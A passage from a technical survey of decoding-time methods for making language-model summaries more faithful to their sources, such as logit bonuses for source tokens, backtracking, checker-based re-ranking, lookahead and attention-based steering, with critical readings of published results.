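Contrasting methods infer what the source supports from how it changes the model's probabilities. Context-Fidelity Boosting (CFB), which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, instead directly adds a bonus to the logit of every token that occurs in the source. The idea comes from watermarking, which slightly favours a chosen set of tokens so that a detector can later count them and identify the text as machine-written.

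### A fixed bonus

If $V_S$ is the set of tokens in the source and $z_t(w)$ is the logit of token $w$ at step $t$, the new logit is

$$\tilde{z}_t(w) = \begin{cases} z_t(w) + \Delta_t(w) & \text{if } w \text{ is in } V_S \\ z_t(w) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the simplest version, $\Delta_t(w)$ is a constant $\delta$. Suppose a token from the source has a probability of 0.30, and the only other candidate, which isn't in the source, has 0.70. A bonus of $\delta = 1$ multiplies the source token's weight by $e$, about 2.72, raising it to 0.82. Dividing both weights by their total, 1.52, gives probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46, so the source token is now more likely.

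The size of this bonus doesn't depend on how much the source changes the model's prediction, and this helps reduce invented additions. In the Mick Lally example, the alternatives to "82" were "in" and "on". Both words occur in almost any article, while "82" probably doesn't occur in this one. Giving the two prepositions a bonus of 1 cuts the probability of "82" from 0.40 to 0.20, while CAD cuts it only to 0.31.

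A fixed bonus is less effective when the model's training strongly favours a different answer. Suppose the model gives the source's answer a probability of 0.01, but would give it 0.00001 without the source. CAD with $\alpha$ = 1 multiplies that 0.01 by 1,000 before the probabilities are rescaled, enough to put the answer first, whereas a bonus of 1 raises it to about 0.03. On NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts the usual answer, Llama3-8B scored 34.9% with the fixed bonus, 58.5% with CAD and 86.5% with AdaCAD. On NQ-Synth, where the passage agrees with what the model learned in training, the fixed bonus scored highest at 73.1%, against 66.8% for CAD and 48.4% for AdaCAD.

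The bonus also cannot separate two tokens that both occur in the source. After "The fire injured", the tokens "nobody" and "the", which could begin "the owner", get the same bonus because both occur in the bakery article. The model can therefore still build a false claim from the article's own words. A good paraphrase gets no bonus if its words are missing from the article.

### Scaling the bonus and sharing it out

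CFB's context-aware version sets the bonus by the Jensen-Shannon divergence $D$ between the predictions with and without the source:

$$\delta(D) = \delta_{\min} + (\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min})\, D$$

AdaCAD recomputes this divergence for every token, but the pseudocode for CFB computes it only once per article, before the summary begins, and uses the same bonus at every later step. The divergence tends to be low when a summary begins, and Wang and colleagues found that it also varies little there from one text to another, so the scaled bonus may be nearly the same for every article.

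The token-aware version shares the bonus out unevenly. It uses the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. For each source token $w$, the program adds up the attention on all its occurrences to get $a_t(w)$. It also computes $s(w)$, the average cosine similarity between the vector for $w$ and the vectors for all the tokens in the source. The bonus is then

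$$r_t(w) = 0.6\, a_t(w) + 0.4\, s(w) \qquad \Delta_t(w) = \delta(D)\,\frac{r_t(w)}{\bar{r}_t}$$

where $\bar{r}_t$ is the average of $r_t$ over the source's tokens. Take an article with 200 different tokens, a similarity of 0.1 for each of them, and $\delta(D)$ = 1. If "Lyon" receives a tenth of the attention, its bonus is 0.10/0.043, or about 2.3. A token that receives no attention still gets 0.9.

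Zhang and colleagues removed each part in turn, using Llama3-8B on CNN/DailyMail:

| Version | ROUGE-L | FactKB |
|---|---|---|
| Full token-aware version | 35.81 | 94.31 |
| Without attention | 35.60 | 93.74 |
| Without the divergence | 35.24 | 93.60 |
| Without word similarity | 4.45 | 66.84 |

Word similarity may help mainly because it is spread fairly evenly over the source's tokens, which keeps any one bonus from growing too large. Without it, the bonus for each token depends on attention alone, and "Lyon" in the example gets a bonus of 20 instead of 2.3. That multiplies its weight by almost 500 million, so the model would write "Lyon" regardless of context. A constant might limit the bonuses just as well. The broken summaries still scored 66.84 on FactKB, so a respectable FactKB score doesn't guarantee readable text.

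### Results on summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested CFB on the instruction-tuned versions of three models. Each cell gives ROUGE-L and then FactKB:

| Model and method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | |
| CAD | 33.2 / 96.4 | 16.6 / 39.2 |
| AdaCAD | 25.7 / 85.7 | 14.5 / 29.2 |
| COIECD | 22.7 / 75.1 | 11.9 / 27.1 |
| CFB, fixed | 34.2 / 95.4 | 14.7 / 54.3 |
| CFB, scaled | 34.1 / 95.9 | 14.6 / 56.0 |
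| CFB, shared out | 34.5 / 96.9 | 14.8 / 48.7 |
| **Llama2-13B** | | |
| CAD | 35.6 / 97.3 | 14.0 / 26.9 |
| AdaCAD | 24.1 / 90.0 | 10.7 / 38.8 |
| COIECD | 19.4 / 80.2 | 9.5 / 9.5 |
| CFB, fixed | 37.4 / 98.9 | 13.8 / 54.4 |
| CFB, scaled | 37.5 / 98.7 | 14.6 / 55.0 |
| CFB, shared out | 36.2 / 97.2 | 15.3 / 37.9 |
| **Llama3-8B** | | |
| CAD | 35.9 / 94.6 | 12.9 / 45.8 |
| AdaCAD | 21.8 / 87.7 | 8.7 / 42.8 |
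| COIECD | 19.1 / 83.5 | 10.6 / 51.9 |
| CFB, fixed | 36.8 / 95.2 | 12.5 / 66.3 |
| CFB, scaled | 36.8 / 97.2 | 12.6 / 66.9 |
| CFB, shared out | 35.8 / 94.3 | 13.2 / 55.3 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the fixed bonus and CAD differ by less than two points on FactKB. On XSum, the fixed bonus scores 15 to 27 points higher than CAD, but its ROUGE-L is slightly lower for all three models. XSum summaries contain more additions from outside the article, so there is more for a penalty on outside words to correct.

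The fixed and scaled versions score almost the same, differing by an average of 0.9 points on FactKB and by at most 0.1 points in accuracy on NQ-Synth. The token-aware version scored 6 to 16 points lower than the fixed bonus on FactKB for XSum, and in the ablation's setting, Llama3-8B on CNN/DailyMail, it scored lower on both measures. It also took 10.4 seconds per CNN/DailyMail article, compared with 1.4 for the fixed bonus and 2.0 for the scaled one. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless chose it for their human evaluation, where it beat CAD and AdaCAD on faithfulness.

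The main table has no row for ordinary decoding, so it can't show how much any of these methods improved the summaries. The rival methods also did unusually badly. On CNN/DailyMail, AdaCAD's ROUGE-L is 7 to 14 points below CAD's, but the two were within about a point of each other when Wang and colleagues tested base models from the same three families. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, while Zhang and colleagues sampled at random for every method. AdaCAD usually adjusts the model's probabilities less than CAD does, which leaves the sampling more random and may explain part of the gap. As in the original tests of CAD, part of CFB's benefit may come from making the sampling less random.

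The size of the bonus matters too. On CNN/DailyMail, moderate values gave the best balance between FactKB and ROUGE scores, and large ones made the summaries worse. On NQ-Synth, a wider range of values worked.

### A learned bonus and required keywords

In an earlier method, the model learns which words to favour. *Focus Attention* (Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) gives a summariser small extra layers that turn each source token into scores for the whole vocabulary. At every step, the model averages these scores, weighted by its attention to each source token, and adds the result to the logits. It can therefore boost words that are not in the article, such as "shop" when the article says "bakery".

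The added layers are trained to predict the vocabulary of the reference summary. XSum references contain many unsupported details, so training may also raise the bonus for words that express those details. On XSum, the average probability that the article entails the summary rose from 39.1% to 41.3% for a summariser built from RoBERTa, and from 43.6% to 44.8% for PEGASUS. None of the gains in faithfulness for PEGASUS was statistically significant.

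Aralikatte and colleagues also tried a hard limit on vocabulary, called focus sampling. The program draws 10,000 tokens that suit the article's topic, adds the most common words, and bans everything else. With this limit, PEGASUS had an entailment score of 33.6%, higher than the 23.2% for nucleus sampling but well below the 44.8% for beam search with no ban. In *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search*, Chen, Wu and colleagues use a softer method that favours tokens close in meaning to the source and penalises repetition.

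*Constrained Abstractive Summarization* (Mao, Ren and colleagues, 2020) makes certain words compulsory instead of only giving them a bonus. A separate program selects up to three key phrases that are in the article but missing from the ordinary summary. Beam search then reserves places for partial summaries that already contain some of them, and no summary may end until it contains them all.

Requiring a word from the source sometimes fixes an error. With "cardiff" as a required word, a summary about a colony of spiders changed "a man from carmarthenshire" to "a man from cardiff". But the model has to put the word somewhere, which can create new errors. When "camilla" was required in a summary about a royal tour, the model kept "duchess of cornwall" and added the false phrase "their son camilla". In another summary, it failed to fit "britannia" into the sentence and put it after the full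 stop.

Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries. They preferred the constrained one in 34% of cases and the ordinary one in 14%, and found no clear difference in 52%. They also gave credit for extra information that matched the reference summary, so the 34% includes some summaries that were more informative but no more faithful.

### Stepping back from an unlikely word

Sometimes a wrong word results from an earlier choice. Once a summary contains "I live in", a place has to come next, even if there is none in the source. Boosting can't help much at that point, and it is better to delete "in" and try another word.

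*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) adds this kind of backtracking to beam search with a method called PINOCCHIO. The method accepts a token if the model is confident, if the token resembles the part of the source the model is attending to, or if it is a very common word. When none of the leading candidates passes, PINOCCHIO deletes the last token of each partial summary and tries again. After several failures, it writes no summary.

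Annotators scored PINOCCHIO's XSum summaries 4.19 out of 5 for consistency with the article, compared with 3.91 for BART with ordinary beam search. Fluency fell from 4.79 to 4.65. However, PINOCCHIO skipped some articles, producing 211 summaries to BART's 282. BART's summaries of the skipped articles scored 0.44 points below its average, so it averaged about 4.06 on the rest. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from skipping hard articles. On CNN/DailyMail, PINOCCHIO backtracked only about three times per 10,000 summaries, and the settings that worked for BART did not carry over to PEGASUS.

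Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, reduced the checks to two. Their method, CoBa, flags a token $v$ if its probability is too low or if its vector is too far from that of every source token $c_i$. For the model Flan-T5, the conditions are

$$p(v \mid D, y_{<t}) < 0.2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_i\, d(v, c_i) > 0.5$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. The program deletes a flagged token, remembers not to try it again at that point, and looks for a replacement. If it finds none, it deletes the word before as well. In the paper's example, the source describes life with a dog. After "I live in", no token reaches 0.2, so CoBa removes "in" and continues with "with my dog". If the search takes too long, the program starts again with greedy decoding, which happened for fewer than 3% of summaries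 at moderate thresholds.

Some data support the probability test. In the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, Flan-T5 gave the first token of an unsupported passage an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for supported tokens, though the values varied widely. Like CPMI's entropy threshold, the test misses errors made with high confidence. "Paris" in the bakery example would easily pass it, and perhaps the distance test too.

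Liu and colleagues compared CoBa with greedy decoding on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Newsroom, another collection of news articles. The AlignScores, out of 100, were:

| Model and method | Newsroom | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, greedy | 76.5 | 72.3 | 84.0 |
| Flan-T5, CAD | 74.6 | 69.4 | 82.8 |
| Flan-T5, CoBa with probability only | 82.1 | 75.2 | 86.9 |
| Flan-T5, CoBa with both tests | 86.5 | 79.1 | 88.4 |
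| LLaMA, greedy | 70.1 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| LLaMA, CAD | 70.6 | 78.3 | 74.0 |
| LLaMA, CoBa with probability only | 71.5 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| LLaMA, CoBa with both tests | 72.9 | 80.5 | 75.9 |

With both tests, CoBa beat greedy decoding by 4 to 10 points for Flan-T5, which is better evidence than a gain over random sampling. For LLaMA the gain was only 0.7 to 2.8 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to LLaMA's summaries being more faithful to begin with, but LLaMA's greedy AlignScores were lower than Flan-T5's on two of the three datasets. Part of the reason may be that they used a looser distance threshold for LLaMA, 0.9 instead of 0.5. For Flan-T5 on Newsroom, adding the distance test to the probability test gained 4.4 points with a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.4 with 0.9.

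The XSum results are not comparable with those in other papers, because Liu and colleagues put the reference summary back at the start of each article. Details that would normally be unsupported therefore appeared in the source. CoBa's gains also look larger against nucleus sampling than against greedy decoding. On CNN/DailyMail, the probability test raised Flan-T5's AlignScore from 70.6 with nucleus sampling to 85.7, but greedy decoding alone reached 84.0.

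CoBa is fast for a method that rewrites its own text. Wan and colleagues' method, which checks trial completions of the summary, got similar AlignScores but took more than ten times as long.

The distance test can also remove correct words. One article reported that a "Scunthorpe midfielder" had extended his contract. Greedy decoding produced "Scunthorpe United", the football club's full name, and CoBa deleted "United" because the article doesn't use it.

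## Can a checker steer the summary while it is being written?

Even with a bonus for words from the source, a model can combine those words into a false claim. A checker can judge the claim itself, but most checkers need complete sentences, and the model has to choose each word before the sentence is complete. The simplest solution is to let the model finish several summaries and then use the checker to choose among them.

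### Choosing among finished summaries

Re-ranking scores all the candidates left at the end of a beam search with a checker, and outputs the highest scorer instead of the most probable one. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried this with five entailment models. If $N(d, s)$ is the probability that source sentence $d$ entails summary sentence $s$, a summary $S$ with $n$ sentences gets the score

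$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

AlignScore has the same design but uses longer chunks of the source in place of single sentences.

Crowdworkers labelled five candidate summaries for each of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a perfect checker could always have picked a correct one. Beam search ranked an incorrect summary first for 42.1% of these articles. Two of the entailment models raised this figure, two lowered it to 38% or 39%, and BERT lowered it to 28.0%.

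Falke and colleagues then used ESIM, one of the models that had shown a small benefit, to re-rank 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 11 times and did the reverse 14 times, so the rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The longer list of candidates may have hurt, because it includes more incorrect summaries that ESIM could score too highly and rank first. BERT might have done better, but the team did not have it for this test.

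In one of their examples, an article reported that the home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. A candidate summary wrongly said the home was "built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shared words and had been trained on text too unlike news.

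Other checkers did better on pairs of sentences from the same data. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) reports that a question-based checker picked the correct sentence more often than BERT or ESIM. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) found that an entailment model's accuracy on its own task did not predict how well it ranked summaries. DAE, which checks links between words, gave more stable results.

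Wan and colleagues re-ranked ten candidates from BART with a combination of four checkers. They chose the weights by linear regression on human judgements of faithfulness:

$$\text{score} = 0.29\,\text{FactCC} - 0.29\,\text{DAE} + 1.97\,\text{BS-Fact} + 0.94\,\text{QuestEval} - 1.91$$

Each checker's score runs from 0 to 1, and DAE is subtracted because it is an error rate. BS-Fact has the largest weight, but its score varies little between summaries, which limits its influence on the combined score. On XSum, about 70% of the rise in the combined score came from FactCC and DAE.

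They also tried each checker alone. On XSum, the chosen summaries scored as follows (lower is better for DAE):

| Summary chosen by | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 89.45 | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 |
| BS-Fact | 90.15 | 22.10 | 56.33 | 37.98 |
| FactCC | 89.44 | 41.93 | 63.47 | 37.01 |
| DAE | 89.54 | 23.27 | 50.82 | 37.28 |
| QuestEval | 89.61 | 23.07 | 60.35 | 41.17 |
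| Combination | 89.79 | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 |

Choosing summaries by their FactCC score almost doubled that score but left the other three unchanged, so the gain probably reflects FactCC's quirks more than better summaries. Choosing by BS-Fact also improved the DAE and QuestEval scores, which is better evidence of a real improvement. The combination did well on all four checkers, but none of those gains is independent because all four were used to choose the summaries.

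Re-ranking can only find a faithful summary if the beam contains one. As Wan and colleagues widened the beam, the best faithfulness score among the candidates rose clearly, while the score of the most probable summary rose only slightly. Some of the increase in the best score is a statistical effect, because the maximum of any noisy score grows with the number of candidates. The result still suggests that the model often writes a more faithful summary than the one it ranks first.

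### Completing the summary to judge the next word

Wan and colleagues' other method, lookahead, brings the checker in at every word. At each step, the program:

1. takes the five most likely next tokens;
2. has the model complete the summary after each of them, usually by greedy decoding;
3. scores each completed summary against the source with BS-Fact;
4. adds the weighted score to the token's log-probability, and throws the completions away.

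If $\hat{y}$ is the summary that the model would write after choosing token $y_t$, the new score is

$$f(y_t) = \log p(y_{1:t} \mid D) + w \cdot h(\hat{y}, D)$$

where $h$ is the checker and $w$ its weight. (The general formula takes the highest $h$ over several completions, but greedy decoding gives only one.) The team chose weights of 25 for CNN/DailyMail and 55 for XSum on validation data.

The weights look large because BS-Fact scores lie close together. In the bakery example, the log-probability of "Paris" is 0.41 higher than that of "Lyon". Suppose the completed summaries score 0.9375 with "Paris" and 0.95 with "Lyon", a gap of 0.0125. A weight of 25 turns that gap into a 0.31 advantage for "Lyon", so the model still writes "Paris", while a weight of 55 turns it into 0.69, enough for the model to write "Lyon".

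The results for BART, with a beam of ten throughout, were:

| Method | ROUGE-L | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | | |
| Beam search | 29.99 | 94.20 | 84.23 | 3.30 | 60.03 |
| Re-ranking | 30.08 | 94.31 | 90.27 | 1.92 | 62.57 |
| Lookahead | 28.66 | 95.32 | 86.10 | 1.68 | 61.80 |
| Lookahead and re-ranking | 28.86 | 95.26 | 91.68 | 1.08 | 63.69 |
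| **XSum** | | | | | |
| Beam search | 37.11 | 89.45 | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 |
| Re-ranking | 36.42 | 89.79 | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 |
| Lookahead | 35.27 | 90.78 | 23.38 | 50.04 | 39.24 |
| Lookahead and re-ranking | 34.71 | 90.78 | 38.86 | 41.04 | 41.94 |

Lookahead selects for a high BS-Fact score, so the rise in that score was expected. It does not use DAE or QuestEval, which makes the fall in DAE errors on XSum, from 63.5 to 50.0, the most useful result in the table. FactCC scores barely changed on XSum, but FactCC is unreliable on that dataset. ROUGE-L fell on both datasets. Unsupported details in the reference summaries are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because they are far less common in CNN/DailyMail than in XSum.

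Lookahead helped less without beam search. Added to greedy decoding, it lowered DAE errors on XSum from 65.4 to 60.5, a third of the drop it achieved with beam search. Lookahead and beam search seem to complement each other, perhaps because beam search can keep a promising but less probable start for several words.

All the discarded completions make lookahead slow. Wan and colleagues therefore used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was BART with lookahead, and the student was another copy of BART that learned from both the reference summaries and the teacher's. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training penalty, the student's total penalty was

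$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{reference summary}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\text{teacher's summary})$$

with $\lambda$ = 1. The student then wrote its summaries by plain greedy decoding. On XSum:

| Model | BS-Fact | DAE errors | QuestEval | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, greedy | 89.28 | 65.35 | 36.51 | 0.39 |
| Teacher with lookahead | 90.51 | 52.50 | 38.72 | 3.00 |
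| Student, greedy | 89.97 | 58.02 | 37.89 | 0.49 |

The student took a sixth of the teacher's time and kept 56% to 62% of the teacher's gain over greedy decoding on these checkers. Part of the shortfall may come from training on the XSum references, from which the student still learned to add unsupported details. The teacher did slightly worse than lookahead in the main results, so the team probably ran it with lighter settings.

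A student model can also serve as the teacher for another round of distillation. Five rounds, starting from re-ranking by BS-Fact, reduced DAE errors to 45.9, lower than with lookahead alone, but ROUGE-L fell from 36.6 after the first round to 33.6 after the fifth. Unlike steering, though, distillation changes the model's weights and needs thousands of training articles.

### Judging an unfinished sentence

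Scoring the partial summary as it stands would take less computation than completing it first. When Wan and colleagues tried this with BS-Fact and greedy decoding, DAE errors fell only from 65.4 to 64.1 on XSum and did not fall at all on CNN/DailyMail. Lookahead completes the summary before scoring it because ordinary checkers do not work well on fragments.

But a completion can contain errors that the fragment does not. Suppose the model has written "A fire at a Lyon bakery on Tuesday", which the article supports, and greedy decoding would continue with "injured the owner". The completed summary fails the check, so lookahead penalises "Tuesday" for a mistake the model might never make. The score doesn't show whether the error is in the fragment or the completion.

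Harary and colleagues trained a checker to judge unfinished sentences directly, a task they call PrefixNLI. Because an unfinished sentence has no definite truth value, they count it as supported if some sensible continuation would turn it into a text that the source entails. If the source says that nobody was hurt, "The fire injured" passes because "nobody" could come next, while "The fire injured the owner" should fail.

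They made the training examples in the same way as the test fragments, by cutting summaries off before or after the first unsupported passage. They left out fragments that end partway through that passage, because the available labels don't determine how to classify them.

Some of the training summaries came from TrueTeacher, a collection of model-written summaries, each with a single label for the whole text. GPT-4 marked where the first error was, for example in a summary that called Francis the new "Pope of Argentina". The team also prompted an OpenAI model to write summaries with one subtle error each, which could be a plausible inference, a changed detail, an emotional interpretation or a false generalisation. One of these summaries gave New Zealand's parliament 170 members instead of 120.

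The resulting checker, MiniTruePrefixes, has a billion parameters. It started as a version of LLaMA trained to check complete summaries, and the further training on fragments changed only its last layer. It scored an F1 of 78.1 on the fragments with deliberate alterations. On RAGTruth, the set with the models' own errors, it scored 47.6 and MiniCheck scored 33.3.

Only about 8% of the RAGTruth fragments are unsupported, so a program that flagged every fragment would have an F1 of about 14, well below the checker's 47.6. But if precision and recall are similar, the checker still misses about half of the unsupported fragments, and about half of the fragments it flags are supported. It does worse in the first third of a sentence, where its F1 was 27.0, compared with 4.9 for the version trained only on complete text.

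The extra training helped with at least one subtle case. A summary began "A US Army veteran has been arrested", but the man in the article had enlisted and then lost his place before basic training. MiniTruePrefixes flagged the error, which the checkers trained on complete text missed.

Harary and colleagues also read 60 of the checker's mistakes: 30 errors it had accepted and 30 supported fragments it had rejected. Missing context explained only 5 of the 60. A third of the accepted errors shared many words or much of their structure with the source, the same weakness Falke's team had found in 2019. The most common reason for wrongly rejecting a fragment was that it contained an inference the source supports but does not state.

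### From a verdict to a penalty

During writing, the program adds each likely next token to the summary so far and has the checker compute $p_i$, the probability that the source entails the result. If $p_i$ is below 0.5, the token's logit changes to

$$z_i + \lambda \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The logarithm is negative below 0.5, so this is a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. With $\lambda$ = 1 and $p_i$ = 0.1, the token's weight before rescaling falls to one ninth. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 5, which makes the penalty much harsher:

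| Entailment probability | Weight kept with $\lambda$ = 1 | Weight kept with $\lambda$ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.00002 |

If the checker gave "Paris" in the bakery example a probability of 0.4, the gentler penalty would bring it exactly level with "Lyon", while the team's penalty would put "Lyon" ahead by five to one. The penalty is just as heavy when the checker wrongly flags a correct word, and at a probability of 0.3 or below it comes close to a ban.

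Tokens with an entailment probability above 0.5 keep their ordinary scores. In early experiments, Harary and colleagues also rewarded tokens with high probabilities, but the writing got worse and ROUGE fell. They then compared cut-offs on 500 articles from each dataset. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the MiniCheck score on XSum from 76.3 to 58.0. The formula suggests this happened because, with a cut-off of 0.8, a token at 0.7 gets a bonus while one at 0.95 gets none, so the program favours doubtful words over safe ones. With a cut-off of 1, every token gets its bonus or penalty, and the MiniCheck score was highest, at 79.4, but ROUGE-L fell from 13.6 to 12.1.

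The checker has to act at the start of an error. Once "Paris" is in the summary, every continuation contains it and should get a low score, so the penalties largely cancel out within that text. Decoding can then avoid the error only by switching to another candidate in the beam. The detection scores don't show how well the checker does at the start of an error, because the test leaves out fragments that end inside an unsupported passage. In RAGTruth, these passages average nearly 12 tokens.

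### Results by model size

Harary and colleagues tested the penalty on three instruction-tuned LLaMA models, with 2,500 articles from each dataset and a beam of three. MiniCheck scores are the average percentage of supported sentences in a summary, and GPT-4.1 rated 1,000 summaries per dataset from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the score without the penalty and then with it:

| Model | MiniCheck, XSum | GPT-4.1, XSum | MiniCheck, CNN/DailyMail | GPT-4.1, CNN/DailyMail |
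|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 66.7 → 74.8 | 2.53 → 3.13 | 71.7 → 79.2 | 3.23 → 3.41 |
| LLaMA 3B | 76.2 → 82.4 | 3.34 → 3.59 | 80.1 → 85.8 | 3.68 → 3.73 |
| LLaMA 8B | 81.5 → 87.0 | 3.63 → 3.84 | 87.9 → 90.8 | 3.87 → 3.90 |

The gains in points shrink as the models get larger, mainly because larger models make fewer errors to begin with. In every row, the penalty cut the share of unsupported sentences by 24% to 30%. The cut was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, a model from another family: 16% on XSum and 20% on CNN/DailyMail.

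On XSum, GPT-4.1's ratings are consistent with MiniCheck's scores. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4.1's ratings rose by only 0.05 and 0.03 for the two larger models, which is within the margin of error. Neither evaluator is fully independent of the method, because MiniCheck and MiniTruePrefixes share training data from ANLI, and MiniTruePrefixes was also trained on errors marked by an earlier GPT-4 model.

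According to the paper's abstract, the 3B model with the checker also matches the 8B model on its own. This is true of their MiniCheck scores on XSum (82.4 and 81.5). On CNN/DailyMail, however, the 8B model scored higher, 87.9 to 85.8, and GPT-4.1 rated its summaries higher on both datasets.

The team also compared other steering methods with the 1B model. On XSum, lookahead reached a MiniCheck score of 70.9 and CAD 70.1, both below the penalty's 74.8. The GPT-4.1 scores were closer, at 3.03 for lookahead, 3.05 for CAD and 3.13 for the penalty. CAD sampled at random from the most likely words, while the penalty used beam search, so part of the penalty's lead over CAD may come from beam search.

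Training the checker on fragments matters most for the strongest model. When Harary and colleagues applied the same penalty with a checker trained only on complete text, the 8B model's MiniCheck score on XSum was 79.7, lower than without steering. But GPT-4.1 rated those summaries higher than the unsteered ones, 3.75 against 3.63, so it is unclear whether the weaker checker does harm here.

The paper's examples are mixed. In one, the ordinary summary of a rowing report had the British crew "finishing second behind the Netherlands", although the crew had held off the Dutch. The steered summary got this right. In another, the ordinary summary said that the footballer Lenny Pidgeley "currently plays for Forest Green", and the steered one called him a "Leatherhead player". Harary and colleagues count this as a correction, but the steered summary looks less faithful than the ordinary one because,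 according to the article, he "had been playing" for Leatherhead and could make his "Rovers debut" that Friday, apparently for Forest Green Rovers.

### Using the model's own attention

A checker can use the model's attention instead of reading the text. When a language model computes its next token, its attention spreads over the source and the words it has already written. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models, explains that a token is more likely to be unsupported if the model attended mainly to its own earlier words. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues turned this into a score in *Lookback Lens* (2024).

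A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights. For one head, let $A_{\text{source}}$ be the average attention per source token and $A_{\text{new}}$ the average per token already written. The lookback ratio is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{source}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

With an 800-token source and 20 summary tokens written so far, a head that puts 80% of its attention on the source averages 0.001 per source token and 0.01 per summary token, which gives a ratio of 0.09. If the source gets 95%, the ratio rises to 0.32.

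LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the main model in the study, has 1,024 heads. The Lookback Lens averages each head's ratio over a passage and feeds the averages to a linear classifier, which estimates the probability that the source supports the passage. A high ratio raises that probability for some heads and lowers it for others. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the second group keeps the text consistent with itself. The classifier worked best with all the heads. They trained it on 1,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts.

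This score can't rank single tokens. The model computes its attention pattern before it picks a token, so all the candidates at one step share it. The program therefore draws eight candidate passages of eight tokens each, keeps the one with the best score, and repeats until the summary ends.

On 1,000 XSum articles, GPT-4o judged 49.0% of the greedy summaries to be fully supported. With other classifiers steering in the same way, and with different passage lengths, the percentages were:

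| Classifier | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 53.2 | 58.6 | 57.7 |
| Entailment model | 57.3 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| Internal features, layer 28 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 47.1 |

At eight tokens, the Lookback Lens came close to the entailment model with far less training data than that model's roughly 731,000 examples. The entailment model improved as the passages got longer, which is consistent with text checkers having trouble with fragments. The classifier based on the language model's internal features had detected errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries better than the Lookback Lens did, but it didn't help on XSum. Drawing eight candidates is therefore not enough by itself, and high accuracy on familiar text is a poor guide to how well a checker will steer.

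In one case, greedy decoding produced a made-up sum of "$100m (£64m)". The Lookback Lens gave low scores to the candidate passages with unsupported content, and the final summary did not contain the error. The same classifier worked on the 13-billion-parameter version of the model after a linear mapping matched the two models' heads, but the gain was smaller, at 3.2 points over a greedy score of 52.9%.

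GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's tendencies. People agreed with 97% of its verdicts on 70 XSum summaries, but they saw each verdict before giving their own opinion.

The Lookback Lens also can't correct an error that appears in all eight candidates, such as the wrong city, because it can only choose among them. Lookahead and the PrefixNLI penalty have a similar limit, because they are restricted to tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability.

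## What do steered summaries say differently?

Most faithfulness checkers give a higher score when a summary corrects a wrong detail, but also when it drops the detail, copies more of the source or ends sooner. Some of these changes make the summary less useful.

### Two examples

Shi and colleagues give two summaries of an article about the actor Mick Lally. Ordinary sampling produced "Westminister actor Pat Lally died in hospital on Tuesday night aged 82". CAD produced "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel, has died in hospital on Tuesday". The printed extract of the article doesn't support "Westminister", "Pat", "night" or the age, and none of these appear in the CAD summary. The CAD summary adds two television series that the article names, though the article ties Lally's fame only to *Glenroe*. It also omits his forename, which was probably in the opening sentence that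 XSum removes, so a model that sticks to the rest of the text can't supply it.

CAD did worse on the Long Beach council meeting in Wang and colleagues' paper, where it copied a line of the transcript and continued with an invented speech. The requested topic was "Fiscal Year 2016", but the meeting was mostly about air pollution from metal-processing plants. Greedy decoding wrote that the council had received and filed the budget report, then added a sentence giving the date the fiscal year ended. AdaCAD wrote the same first sentence with "Citywide" added at the end, and its only advantage over greedy decoding here was that it left out the second sentence.

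### Copying and rephrasing

Copying is an easy way to keep a summary faithful, because the source nearly always supports its own sentences and any rephrasing can introduce an error. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences differ more from the source's wording.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, introduced a score for rephrasing called MINT. Let $p_n$ be the share of the summary's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the source. Let $r$ be the length of the longest shared series of words, counted as in ROUGE-L but against the source, divided by the length of the summary. MINT is 1 minus the harmonic mean of five such shares:

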